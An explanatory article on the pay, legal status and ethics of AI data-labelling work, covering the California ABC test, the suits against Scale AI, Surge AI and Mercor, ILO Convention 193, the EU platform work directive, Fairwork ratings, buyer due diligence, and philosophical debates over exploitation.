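Two labellers can do the same job in the same office on very different terms. Arets interviewed Ephantus Kanyugi, who labelled images and maps in Nairobi for the outsourcing company CloudFactory, for *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. Its regular employees had insurance, a pension, bonuses and maternity leave, but Kanyugi was a freelancer and was paid only for the hours he worked. He made about $180 a month and spent about $80 of it on travel.

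The table shows what depends on status for a labeller in California, where many data vendors have their headquarters.

| | Employee | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage and overtime | Yes | No |
| Meal and rest breaks | Yes | No |
| Business expenses | The employer repays them | The worker bears them |
| Paid sick leave | Yes | No |
| Social Security and Medicare taxes | Shared with the employer | The worker pays both shares |
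| Federal protection for organising | Yes, for most | No |

Suppose a labeller in California has the week described in the section on pay, with 20 paid hours at $21 and ten unpaid hours, for an average of $14 an hour. Federal law lets an employer average pay over the week, so $14 satisfies the federal minimum of $7.25. California does not allow averaging, and its minimum wage in 2026 is $16.90. If the labeller is an employee and all ten unpaid hours count as work, the employer owes another $169. The five hours spent waiting for tasks at home might not count, which would reduce the claim to $84.50. A contractor has no minimum-wage claim.

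A vendor also saves on taxes by using contractors. An American employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes is 7.65%, or $1.53 on an hour's pay of $20.

### California's ABC test

California law presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut this, a company must prove three things, which King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* sets out:

- **A.** The worker is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in practice.
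- **B.** The work is outside the company's usual business.
- **C.** The worker has an established, independent business of the same kind.

A company must prove all three conditions, or the worker counts as an employee. Suppose a vendor hires a freelance translator to compare chatbot answers in Portuguese. She chooses her own hours and has other clients, so the vendor might satisfy A and C. But a vendor that sells labelled data will struggle to satisfy B, which requires showing that labelling is outside its usual business. B would be easier to satisfy if the translator instead labelled pictures of vegetables for a supermarket's shopping app.

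The test has exceptions. For some licensed professions, including lawyers and doctors, California courts can use an older test that weighs many factors, above all the company's right to control how the work is done. A vendor that hires experts therefore can't assume that all its workers will be classified the same way. Other US states and the federal government have their own tests.

### The suits against Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

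| Company | Where and when workers sued | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | California state court, December 2024 | $12.5 million settlement with preliminary approval |
| Surge AI | California state court, May 2025 | No public ruling or settlement seems to exist |
| Mercor | Federal court in Texas, May 2026 | In June 2026, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration |

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, alleged that Scale promised recruits $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or refused their pay when a project ran past its time limit (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025). He also alleged that Scale took screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. These claims are relevant to control, the first part of the ABC test.

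Scale disputed the claims. It has defended its use of contractors by pointing out that people on Remotasks, another of its platforms, choose when and how much they work. That helps with part A of the ABC test, which requires that workers be free from the company's control, though employees can have flexible hours too. It doesn't help with part B, which requires that the work be outside the company's usual business.

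The parties settled through a mediator before trial. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, reports that the settlement fund covers California residents who worked as Scale contributors, directly or through two other companies, between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. Scale denies liability. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the labellers were employees, and labellers at other vendors can't cite the case as a precedent.

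The sum may mean little to each worker. If the class had 30,000 members (an invented figure) and a third of the fund went on legal costs, each would receive an average of $278, less than two weeks of the $169 weekly claim in the example above. A buyer shouldn't assume that a large total repays workers in full.

The workers' claims against Surge described here are allegations, not court findings. Clarkson Law Firm represents the workers, and its *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes the case from their side. The suit seeks unpaid wages, overtime, penalties and a change in Surge's practices. In *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action*, the firm alleges that Surge required unpaid training and gave workers little say over their projects, pay or deadlines. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports an allegation that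 Surge gained a "major windfall in labor costs" by misclassifying workers.

In a larger suit, a worker claims that Mercor treated more than 30,000 workers as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Mercor replied that the worker had to go to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Many arbitration agreements also require each worker to bring a claim alone, and few people will do that over a few hundred dollars. If Mercor wins this point, the court may never decide whether its contractors are employees.

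Public officials can sue even where workers have agreed to arbitration. In October 2026, Lyft agreed to pay $272.5 million, almost 22 times Scale's settlement, over claims that it had misclassified its drivers. California officials called this the largest settlement of its kind in the state's history, according to Law360's *Lyft To Pay $272.5M To Settle California Misclassification Suit*. Federal officials have been less active on labelling. The US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale in May 2025, the same day another worker filed a wage suit, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*.

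By April 2026, contractors had also filed at least seven class actions against Mercor over a data breach that allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots, according to a Wall Street Journal extract republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Classifying the workers as employees would not have prevented the breach, because a vendor can lose employees' data just as easily.

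### Convention 193

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it and Britain abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) applies to companies that use automated decision-making to organise paid work, online or in person. It covers employees and contractors. It would clearly cover a labeller on Outlier, but might not cover one in an outsourcing firm's office if human managers assign all the work. An outsourcing firm that supplies workers to a platform counts as an intermediary, and states that allow intermediaries must divide responsibility between the two companies. States can exclude limited categories of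 platforms or workers after consulting employers and unions.

On pay, the treaty gives employees and contractors different rights:

- Everyone must receive what they are owed on time and in full, with clear information about deductions.
- Employees must earn at least the minimum wage, where one exists.
- For contractors, governments need only "give consideration" to a similar guarantee.

The text has no rule on unpaid waiting. A contractor who spends three hours looking for tasks and one hour doing them is owed whatever the contract promises for the hour of work.

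Under Article 9, states are to classify workers mainly by the facts of how they work and earn, rather than by what their contracts call them. The article contains no presumption that anyone is an employee, so two countries could ratify the treaty and still classify the same labeller differently. Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026) notes that such a presumption was possible before the final negotiations.

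The rules on automated decisions would change more for labellers. Platforms must tell people before they start whether automated systems will monitor them, evaluate them or affect their access to work. People can ask for a written explanation if such a system makes a decision that seriously harms their access to work. Workers can also ask for a review if the decision withholds pay, suspends an account or ends the engagement, and humans must be involved in the process.

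A labeller whose tasks disappear overnight, as happens on Surge's platform, could use these rights if software made the decision. The right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions, so if a manager removed the labeller, the treaty's main protection would be a ban on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful removals.

The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it enters into force a year after the second ratification, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027. An American vendor could still have to comply abroad, because each state that ratifies must apply the treaty to platforms that operate in its territory and labellers who work there. The ILO had also planned a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance, but negotiators ran out of time to finish it.

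### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work goes further than the ILO treaty on employment status. When the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise.

| | Convention 193 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work it covers | Platform workers in states that ratify | Platform workers in the EU, wherever the platform is based |
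| Employment status | States must ensure correct classification, mainly from the facts | Presumed employee if the facts show direction and control |
| Contractors' pay | States must consider a minimum | Sets no minimum |
| Closing an account | Explanation and review on request if the decision was automated | A person must make the decision, and the worker gets written reasons |
| How it takes effect | Ratification | National law, due by 2 December 2026 |

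California's presumption of employment applies from the start, while the EU's applies only once there is evidence of control. A labeller in Lisbon could trigger the EU presumption by showing that an American platform sets her pay, tracks her screen and blocks her account if she is slow. A consultant who negotiates a fee and decides how to do the work would find it harder.

The directive also protects contractors from some kinds of automated management. For example, platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Contractors as well as employees can ask for an explanation of decisions that software made or supported, a broader right than the ILO treaty gives.

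A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, but a labeller normally needs the national law to bring a claim against a private company. The deadline for passing those laws does not guarantee that labellers in all 27 states can use the directive's rights, so a buyer has to check whether each labeller's country has passed its law and what evidence of control that law requires.

### Kenya's courts and proposed rules

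A lawsuit in Kenya is testing whether labellers and moderators can hold an outsourcing firm's client responsible. Former Facebook moderators sued both Sama, the outsourcing firm, and Meta, its client. Meta argued that it was not their employer and that Kenyan courts could not hear the case against it. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya.

That ruling established that Kenyan courts could hear the case, but it did not decide whether Meta had employed the moderators or broken the law. Hiring through an outsourcing firm therefore does not automatically keep a foreign client out of a Kenyan court.

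A bill introduced in Kenya's Senate in 2024 proposed protecting clients by making outsourcing firms answerable for claims by the firms' workers. This might attract foreign business, but it could leave workers with claims only against a local company with little money. Kenya's Data Labelers Association has begun drafting a code of conduct with the ministries responsible for labour and information technology, among others. Arets reports that the draft calls for fair pay, sick leave and maternity leave. A code can set expectations quickly, but labellers can't enforce it in court unless a law or contract adopts it.

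### How labellers have organised

Kanyugi and nine other data workers formed a collective at the end of 2023. They wanted to create a trade union but found this difficult under Kenyan rules, so they founded the Data Labelers Association instead in early 2025. It gained 800 members within a few months, partly because its founders had trained thousands of labellers and kept their contact details.

Some of the association's demands reflect Kanyugi's own work on Remotasks, where he first earned $10 to $20 an hour but later earned $2 for three hours' work. He says a client could refuse to pay for a whole batch because of one bad image. The association also wants an end to strict confidentiality agreements, according to Koebler.

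According to Kanyugi, CloudFactory is willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. This is the association's account of a promise, and it doesn't show that conditions have changed. Most members keep their membership secret because they fear losing work, which makes it hard for the association to bargain openly on their behalf.

Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, collects other cases for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies:

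- **Appen's Google raters.** After American raters complained and organised with the Alphabet Workers Union, their pay rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen.
- **GlobalLogic's Google raters.** In September 2025, news organisations reported that GlobalLogic had fired people who worked on Google's Gemini models and AI search after they raised concerns about pay and conditions.
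- **Covalen's workers in Dublin.** In January 2026, people who provided services to Meta, including AI training, went on strike for union recognition and better pay, leave and redundancy terms.

Workers at Appen won a 45% pay rise by organising, but the company depended on Google for about 30% of its revenue. After Google ended its contract, Appen cut at least 100 employees, and nobody has published the number of contractors who lost work. Google said it ended the contract to improve efficiency. The timing does not prove that the pay rise was the reason, but an agreement with a vendor gives workers little security if the client can take its business elsewhere.

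American labour law protects most employees who act together to improve their conditions, but not independent contractors. A contractor who complains in a group chat can therefore lose access to work with less legal recourse than an employee who does the same.

### What Fairwork checks

A court case may take years, so a buyer can't rely on one to find bad conditions. Fairwork, a research project led from the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB in Berlin, scores companies on five principles. Each principle is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only after the first. Its researchers study contracts and policies, interview managers and ask workers whether the policies are followed.

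Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025), in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5*, applied the method to Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that gives labelling work to refugees and people in conflict zones. The company hires some labellers directly and reaches others through partner organisations in countries such as Syria, Afghanistan and Kenya. On average, about 125 people worked for it each quarter.

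| Principle | First point | Second point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Local minimum wage for all hours, on time and in full | Local living wage | 2 |
| Conditions | Steps to reduce the risks of the work | Income during illness and help with health costs where public care falls short | 1 |
| Contracts | Clear terms with a party subject to local law | Secure employment and reliable checks on subcontractors | 1 |
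| Management | Fair treatment and a right to appeal | Clear rules for data use, explanations and appeals | 2 |
| Representation | Freedom of association and a collective voice | Bargaining, a recognised union or a cooperative | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **6 out of 10** |

To score pay, an auditor has to ask labellers how much they actually receive. Humans in the Loop had a minimum rate of €4 an hour in 2024, but its first random check found that people in some places could lose up to 40% to bank charges, currency conversion and taxes, which would leave them with €2.40.

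The company then raised its minimum to €5 and barred partners from deducting more than 10% for banking, conversion and related fees. Labellers should now receive at least €4.50 if there are no other deductions. The company also began asking at least 10% of its workers each quarter how much they had been paid.

Humans in the Loop made 14 changes during the assessment. Others included:

- a form for every labeller that states the pay, the expected length of the project and the quality targets
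- an email address for complaints that bypasses the local partner
- health and safeguarding training in the labeller's own language
- no penalty for missed work when a labeller can document illness, caring duties or an emergency. Previously, three "strikes" could mean no work for six months

Fairwork withheld the second point for conditions because the company's freelancers had no paid time off. A health fund offered up to €1,533 towards treatment, but on a first-come, first-served basis. Fairwork also withheld both points for representation because the company had not clearly committed to bargaining with an independent workers' group. It had a board of worker representatives, but the company chose the members from applications, and some labellers had never heard of the board. The company agreed to hold elections in 2026.

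The score is better evidence of the company's rules than of their results. Several rules dated from March or April 2025, and the research ended in May, so there was little time to see whether partners followed them. The researchers received 19 survey responses and interviewed six people, and could not recruit workers from every partner. The company and its partners passed on the invitations, which may have affected who answered. A buyer using this score should ask for the results of later pay checks.

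Fairwork awards a point only when it finds clear evidence, so a missing point doesn't prove mistreatment. A company that refuses to cooperate can score badly for lack of documents. Fairwork's "Fairwork Onboard" certificate marks an initial commitment, while "Fairwork Endorsed" requires a company to meet expectations in a follow-up audit one to two years after it starts making changes.

### What the large buyers disclose

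Silva used public sources to identify the companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and found at least 30. Amazon used 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft used 15 each. The true numbers are probably higher, because the developers publish little. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to name the labelling services behind their AI models.

Silva's study mainly shows how buyers' decisions can affect suppliers' terms. Some vendors got between 14% and 48% of their revenue from one technology company, while large buyers usually had several vendors and could move work between them. A vendor in that position may find it hard to refuse a lower price or a shorter deadline. Despite its title, the study does not compare contracts clause by clause.

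Fairwork had assessed four of the 30 suppliers, and all scored below 5. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage and one protected freedom of association. Appen told SOMO that it had since introduced rates at least equivalent to the local minimum wage for all contributors. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation too subjective in key areas and repeated its assurance about local minimum wages.

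The developers' own standards are mostly general:

| Company | What it has published or said | What a labeller still can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Supplier standards that require safe conditions, dignity and respect | Whether Amazon checks pay on labelling projects |
| Anthropic | A commitment in its 2025 Claude 4 system card to use only platforms that support fair pay and safe practices | The pay rate, or how Anthropic checks it |
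| Google | Guidelines for the ethical sourcing of data work | Which vendors have to follow them, and with what results |
| Microsoft | A human rights assessment that identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks | Which vendors had these problems, and whether they fixed them |
| OpenAI | A statement to AFP that it has strict workplace safety rules for subcontractors | What the rules say about pay and unpaid time |

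Meta has argued in court that the outsourcing firm was responsible for the Kenyan moderators. A company can publish a supplier standard and still take that position, because saying that it expects good conduct from vendors is different from accepting liability when they break the standard.

Amazon's cloud marketplace lets customers hire labelling vendors that Amazon has screened for security and for whether staff sign confidentiality agreements. Silva found no indication that the screening covers labour conditions, so passing it does not show that a vendor's labellers earn the minimum wage.

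### What a buyer can demand and verify

A buyer has the most influence over a vendor before signing the contract. Each demand below is paired with evidence that goes beyond a statement of the vendor's policy.

| Demand | How to verify it |
|---|---|
| A list of all subcontractors and countries, with no additions without consent | Compare the list with payment records |
| The employment status of labellers in each country, with reasons | Have a local lawyer compare the contract with the actual instructions and monitoring |
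| A minimum effective hourly pay after fees, including training and required waiting | Compare labellers' bank receipts with their total hours |
| Payment for time spent on rejected or abandoned tasks | Pick rejected tasks at random and trace the payments |
| A human decision, written reasons and an appeal before removal | Read a sample of removals and count how many appeals succeeded |
| Confidentiality terms that let labellers discuss pay and conditions | Read the agreement that labellers sign |
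| No ban on joining a union or bringing claims together | Read the platform's terms and speak to a workers' group |
| Limits on recordings and other personal data, with deletion dates | Ask for deletion records and the vendor's plan for a breach |
| Notice and some pay when a project stops early | Check the buyer's own right to cancel, since the vendor's promise may depend on it |

Contract terms can take away rights that a labeller would otherwise have. Silva cites a report that one platform used by Google made workers give up the right to take collective legal action. A buyer that reads only its own agreement with the vendor would miss such a clause.

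The price itself is also evidence. The earlier project of 10,000 comparisons needs about 1,443 hours from labellers, including training and replacements, plus $3,880 for review. Suppose a vendor bids $30,000, promises labellers $20 an hour and keeps a third of the price. That leaves $20,000 for labour, and the most it can pay labellers is

($20,000 − $3,880) / 1,443 = $11.17 an hour

The vendor must be planning to accept a lower margin, use fewer hours or pay less than it promised. The buyer should ask which one before accepting the bid.

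Interviews can miss underpayment that affects only a few workers unless the sample is large enough. Suppose 125 people work on a project and the buyer interviews 13 at random, about the share that Humans in the Loop contacts each quarter. If the vendor underpays 25 of the 125, the buyer has a 95% chance of interviewing at least one of them. If the vendor underpays only six, the chance is 49%, and the buyer would need to interview about 40 people to raise it to 91%.

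With only 25 labellers, the buyer can interview all of them. Half-hour interviews would cost $250 for the labellers' time at $20 an hour and $625 for an interviewer at $50 an hour. The total of $875 is under 2% of the original project's $48,871 price. The buyer should choose people from the payment list, include some who have left, and keep their answers from the vendor.

These demands could make the buyer the labellers' employer, depending on national law. The risk is greater if the buyer directs individuals, sets their shifts or decides whom to dismiss. Requiring a minimum rate and checking that the vendor pays it involves less control, but a local lawyer should still review the terms.

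The contract should also say what happens when a check finds underpayment. The buyer can require the vendor to pay the labellers what they are owed within 30 days, and can hold back part of the vendor's fee until the labellers confirm receipt. Ending the contract at once may protect the buyer's reputation, but it could leave the people who reported the problem without back pay or a job.

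## Judging whether the terms are fair

A vendor's terms can be unfair even if it obeys the law and pays everything it promised. Fairness is hardest to judge when a labeller accepts the work freely and gains from it.

*Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) describes a Venezuelan family in that position. María and Rogelio lost their livelihoods in Colombia when the pandemic struck, and went home without an income. A friend told them about Hive and Remotasks, two platforms that paid in dollars for labelling images. Their 13-year-old son tried Hive first, on an old school computer, and eventually earned 18 cents. Rogelio made just over $2 on his first day. In December 2020 the family earned $20 in a day, their most so far, but early the next year the pay fell sharply. By the summer, they no longer earned the $5 a week on Hive that they needed to withdraw any money. They told Posada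 they were grateful for what the platforms had once provided.

If labellers chose the work and were glad of it, how could anyone have wronged them? Philosophers have long debated the same question about sweatshops (clothing factories with low pay and poor conditions), and most of their arguments also apply to labelling.

### The defence from consent and benefit

Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, sets out the defence in steps. Applied to labelling, it runs:

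1. Most labellers choose the work, though they may have few options.
2. Their choice is strong evidence that they prefer it to their other options.
3. Taking away the option they prefer would therefore probably harm them.
4. Their choice is also free enough that taking the work away would violate their autonomy.
5. Other things being equal, it is wrong to harm people or violate their autonomy.
6. So, other things being equal, it is wrong to take the work away.

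Zwolinski doesn't claim that the choice is fully free. Suppose a kidnapper asks a captive which of two meals she prefers, then serves her the other. This wrongs her further, because even a captive's choice shows what she wants. Similarly, poverty may leave a labeller with only bad options, but removing the best of them doesn't help the labeller.

This argument is aimed at outsiders who would ban or boycott the work. As Zwolinski acknowledges, it doesn't show that the employer treats workers well, or even permissibly. A buyer that wants to defend its own rates needs a further argument, the nonworseness claim. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer formulated this claim but did not accept it, as *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* points out.

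Suppose one developer pays Venezuelans $2 an hour to label street scenes, while another has a model do the labelling. Few people would say the second developer wrongs Venezuelans by not hiring them. The first developer makes its labellers better off, with their agreement and without harming anyone else. According to the nonworseness claim, it therefore can't be acting worse than the second.

Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, replies that this argument treats pay as a gift. If you bake a cake alone and offer your neighbour a thin slice, your neighbour has no right to a bigger one. But if you supply the oven and ingredients and your neighbour does the baking, the cake belongs to both of you. You were free to choose another baker, but that doesn't entitle you to decide how much of the cake this one gets. Labelled data is also a joint product, because the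 developer can't use unlabelled images for this purpose and the labeller has nothing to label without the developer's images. A developer is free to hire nobody, but if it hires someone, it owes that person a fair share.

This is a good answer to the idea that any pay is enough because it is better than none, but it doesn't settle how large the labeller's share should be. A defender of low pay can also argue that labellers sell their share when they accept the wage. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether people with no good alternative can fairly sell their share for very little.

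A low wage can also be wrong even if a boycott isn't the right response, since a boycott might leave labellers without that income. But this doesn't excuse the buyer, because the buyer can raise the wage.

### Taking unfair advantage of need

Zwolinski recounts a case in which a tugboat's master offered a ship in distress a rope for £1,000. The ship's master agreed, then sued and got £800 back. The rescue had left the ship's owner better off, but the court still found the price unjust. The same reasoning can be applied to labelling:

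1. A labeller urgently needs money and has few other ways to earn it.
2. The buyer can therefore get the work on terms that the labeller would otherwise refuse.
3. It is unfair to use someone's need to get such terms, even if both sides gain.
4. So the buyer exploits the labeller, even though the labeller is better off.

Most people work partly because they need money, so the third premise needs a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Exploitation* (2001, last revised 2022) surveys several ways to define a fair price, each of which has problems.

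| Standard | What makes a price fair | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | Both sides gain about equally from the deal | Someone dying of thirst who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water gains far more than the seller |
| Basic needs | Both sides gain enough to meet their basic needs | A rich person can still cheat another rich person |
| Fair market price (Wertheimer) | A competitive market would produce it, with good information and no undue pressure | If many people are poor, this price may be very low |
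| No past injustice (Hillel Steiner) | It is no lower because of an earlier injustice | It is hard to know what people would have earned otherwise |

The encyclopedia gives an example of unequal gains. An employer gains $10 from an hour's work and pays $3 to a worker who needs $2 to subsist, so the worker comes out $1 ahead and the employer $7. This looks unfair. But if we judge fairness by comparing the two sides' gains, a wage can become fairer because the worker has become more desperate. Suppose $2 is also what the worker could earn elsewhere, and that this alternative disappears. The same $3 wage now gives the worker $3 of a $10 gain instead of $1 of an $8 gain.

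Zwolinski objects that critics blame employers inconsistently. In 1996, workers at Nike's plant in Serang, Indonesia, earned 5,200 rupiahs a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Critics faulted Nike for paying its workers too little, but most people did not fault it for doing nothing for farm workers, who were poorer.

The philosopher Ruth Sample answers that profiting from someone's need is disrespectful in a way that merely neglecting them is not. Zwolinski doubts that an agreement people freely accept is disrespectful. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that the parties' consent is probably valid in many standard cases of exploitation, so those deals may not be wrong. So it matters what makes consent valid. A labeller who doesn't know their effective hourly pay, or who expects to lose future work by refusing a task, has consented in a weaker sense than one who knows the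 terms and can safely refuse.

### The structural view

Both arguments so far are ways to judge a single deal between a buyer and a labeller. In *Platform Extractivism* (2026), the source of the family's story, Posada looks at the conditions that made such deals possible. He argues that labelling platforms took advantage of Venezuela's economic collapse and targeted vulnerable people to profit from their insecure work.

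The political philosopher Iris Marion Young provides a theory of what is wrong with such conditions. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, calls an injustice structural when many people's ordinary actions, within accepted rules, combine to leave large groups at risk of domination or deprivation while others gain. For labelling, the argument would be:

1. Poverty, weak labour protection and competition between vendors leave many labellers with little power to refuse bad terms.
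2. Developers and vendors benefit from this and help to keep it going, even when they follow the usual rules.
3. People who depend on each other's work owe each other fair terms, even across borders.
4. So a deal can be part of an injustice even if both sides gain and neither cheats.

Posada's evidence supports the first premise best. He interviewed 38 data workers and analysed web traffic and labelling instructions. The interviews show how people came to depend on the platforms, but not how common each experience was. The claim that platforms targeted Venezuelans needs more than traffic data. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Posada recalls that a colleague had noticed heavy traffic from Venezuela to data-work platforms and could not explain it. Platforms seeking out Venezuelans would produce heavy traffic, but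 so would news of dollar pay spreading among friends, as it did to María and Rogelio.

In a later paper, Zwolinski replies that background injustice matters but should play fairly little part in deciding whether a particular employer exploits its workers. This is a fair objection to blaming Hive for Venezuela's inflation. But Hive set the minimum for withdrawals, so a family that earns $4 in a week and can't withdraw it has a complaint against the platform.

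The defence from consent also doesn't cover the son's work, because a 13-year-old can't give the kind of consent it relies on. A buyer can ask how a platform checks its workers' ages and whether it can detect several people sharing an account.

### Consent without knowing the client or the purpose

*Platform Extractivism* (Democracy Now!, 2026) reports that most of the workers Posada studied did not know whom they were working for or why. A labeller who outlines people in aerial photographs, for example, might be helping to train a rescue drone or a weapon without knowing which. If they would help with one but refuse the other, they have agreed to draw outlines for money but have not really agreed to the project.

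One reply is that ordinary jobs involve similar ignorance. Someone who makes screws does not know where they all end up, and a person can knowingly accept a job whose client is secret. Zwolinski adds that workers can be told more, which is usually better than taking the work away.

That reply works for the client's name, which many labellers may not care about, but it is weaker for uses that people have moral or personal reasons to avoid. A vendor can keep the name secret and still say whether the data is for military use, surveillance, sexual content or a system meant to do the labeller's own job. It could also ask labellers when they join which of these uses they would refuse, and not offer them those projects. Keeping a use secret probably does little harm if hardly anyone objects to it, but if a third of labellers would refuse it, the vendor has been getting their help by not telling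 them what the data is for.

Telling labellers what a project is for helps less when they can't afford to refuse it. A labeller with no other income may learn that a project is for a weapon and do it anyway, so the information is most useful if the vendor also offers other work at the same rate.

### Paying people to train their replacements

The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* reports how four freelance journalists felt about such work.

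- **Khaleda Khan**, in Canada, spent six months at xAI correcting its chatbot Grok. The pay was better than in journalism, and Khan could use reporting skills. But Khan also wondered, "Am I helping make something that will replace me?" When the contract ended, Khan was competing with AI as a freelancer sooner than expected.
- **Darius Osborne**, in the United States, could not find a staff job after university and labels data for Meta. The steady income lets him keep reporting in his free time. He often thinks he is training his replacement.
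- **Bisma Farooq**, in India, labelled images and text for Invisible Technologies to pay bills. Competing for tasks was exhausting, and Farooq has stopped taking them.
- **Bettina Blass**, in Germany, spent a year and a half teaching a start-up's editing tool to write news articles. Journalism usually paid better, but Blass thinks it makes sense for journalists to learn about AI early.

Four people can't represent a profession, but they show that someone can value the work and still worry about its effects. None of them rejected AI outright. Osborne and Blass took comfort in how much human help the models still needed, though that need could shrink quickly as models improve.

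Others earn much more. One playwright in Josh Dzieza's investigation was making $10,000 a month from training AI, according to an extract in Longreads. Dzieza argues that such work lasts only until a model can imitate it, so people eventually run out of skills to sell.

The case against this kind of work has three premises:

1. The data may reduce demand for the work of everyone in a profession.
2. The labeller's fee pays for hours worked and not for this later loss, and colleagues who never sold any data get nothing.
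3. It is unfair to impose such a loss on people who had no say and get no share of the gains.

The best reply is that people have no general right to be protected from competition. A lawyer who writes a clear guide to leases may take work from other lawyers, but tenants benefit. The same could be true of a model that gives cheap legal advice. Still, the nonworseness claim can't settle the matter here, because it covers only deals that harm nobody else.

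Daron Acemoglu, an economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, has argued for collective bargaining over data. One person's data can often replace another's, so individuals have little power over the price because a developer can easily find another seller if one refuses.

Suppose a developer needs data from any 100 of 1,000 translators. It offers them $3,000 each, and the finished model will cost every translator $10,000 in lost work. A translator who refuses will still lose $10,000 if 100 others accept, so each does better by selling. As a group, they receive $300,000 and lose $10 million. If they bargained together, they could demand a higher price, a share of the model's revenue or limits on its use.

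Such a group would be hard to form, because a vendor can recruit translators in other countries and a developer can generate some of its data with a model. American competition law can also treat independent contractors who agree on prices as a cartel. If the translators blocked the model, people who can't afford a translator would lose out. Collective bargaining is therefore easier to defend as a way to share the gains than as a way to block the model.

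### Who is responsible when the parties never meet

The clothing trade in Young's example has the same kind of supply chain as labelling. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which dealt with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who hired factories, and some of the work went to people sewing at home. Factory owners could say that the prices they were offered left them little choice about wages, while the companies above them often had no legal responsibility for the factories.

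Young therefore distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. The first is *liability*, which belongs to whoever caused a particular past wrong, such as a vendor that steals wages. The second is *social connection*, which makes everyone who takes part in an unjust system partly responsible for changing it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. They can change it only by acting together, and those with more power have more responsibility.

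*Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* argues that Young's model of shared responsibility in many ways suits outsourcing, subcontracting and app-based platforms better than a model based on blame for past actions. The weakness of Young's model is that when everyone shares a duty, each party can wait for the others to act. Young acknowledges that the model doesn't specify how much each party must do.

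One way to divide responsibility for fair terms is to hold each party responsible for the terms it controls. The developer sets the price and deadline and knows what the data is for, so it should pay enough for decent wages and disclose the purpose. The vendor decides how much of the price reaches labellers. The platform controls withdrawal limits and unpaid waiting. If the developer's price is too low for the vendor to pay labellers fairly, both are responsible, because the vendor could have refused the contract.

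Young also gives workers a share of the responsibility, since they have the strongest interest in change and know most about their conditions. She cites research showing that monitoring schemes run by employers without real involvement from workers are often ineffective or even harmful. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in countries including Venezuela, Kenya and Syria researched their own workplaces with their colleagues. But workers who could lose their accounts for speaking up can't do much without support from others, as Young recognises.

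### Two offers compared

Suppose a platform offers $2 an hour for outlining objects in street scenes to someone who could earn $1.50 an hour elsewhere. Each hour of labels is worth $12 to the developer after its other costs. A vendor offers a lawyer $100 an hour to write rubrics for a model that drafts contracts. The lawyer could earn $70 an hour elsewhere, and the work is worth $130 an hour to the developer.

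| | The $2 offer | The $100 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's gain per hour | $0.50 | $30 |
| Developer's gain per hour | $10 | $30 |
| Consent and benefit | Acceptable if the labeller understands the terms | Acceptable to the lawyer, but other lawyers may lose work |
| Basic needs | Unfair if $2 doesn't cover them | Fair if there are enough hours |
| Fair market price | Fair only if competing buyers would pay no more | Probably fair |
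| Structural view | Unjust if the labeller's poverty gives them no real power to refuse | Less concern about the lawyer, more about colleagues with no say |

Higher pay would do much more to fix the first offer than the second. At $6 an hour, the labeller would gain $4.50 and the developer $6. Raising the lawyer's rate to $120 would do nothing for a junior colleague whose work the model takes over. Helping that colleague would require something like Acemoglu's collective bargaining, or a tax on the gains to pay for retraining.

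The lawyer isn't necessarily secure either. Hendrix notes that gig-style terms are now spreading to doctors and lawyers. A lawyer who gets only five hours a week at $100 an hour earns $26,000 a year. If the lawyer has been laid off and has no other work, the offer starts to raise the same questions about need as the $2 one. Posada told Hendrix that the institutions and companies behind early AI ethics principles rarely mentioned labour, and then only as a future question, although AI already depended on data workers.

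If the buyer cancelled the $2 project, the labeller would earn 50 cents an hour less, so defenders and critics of such jobs can often agree that the buyer should raise pay rather than leave. Young notes that campaigners against sweatshops rarely call for factories to close.

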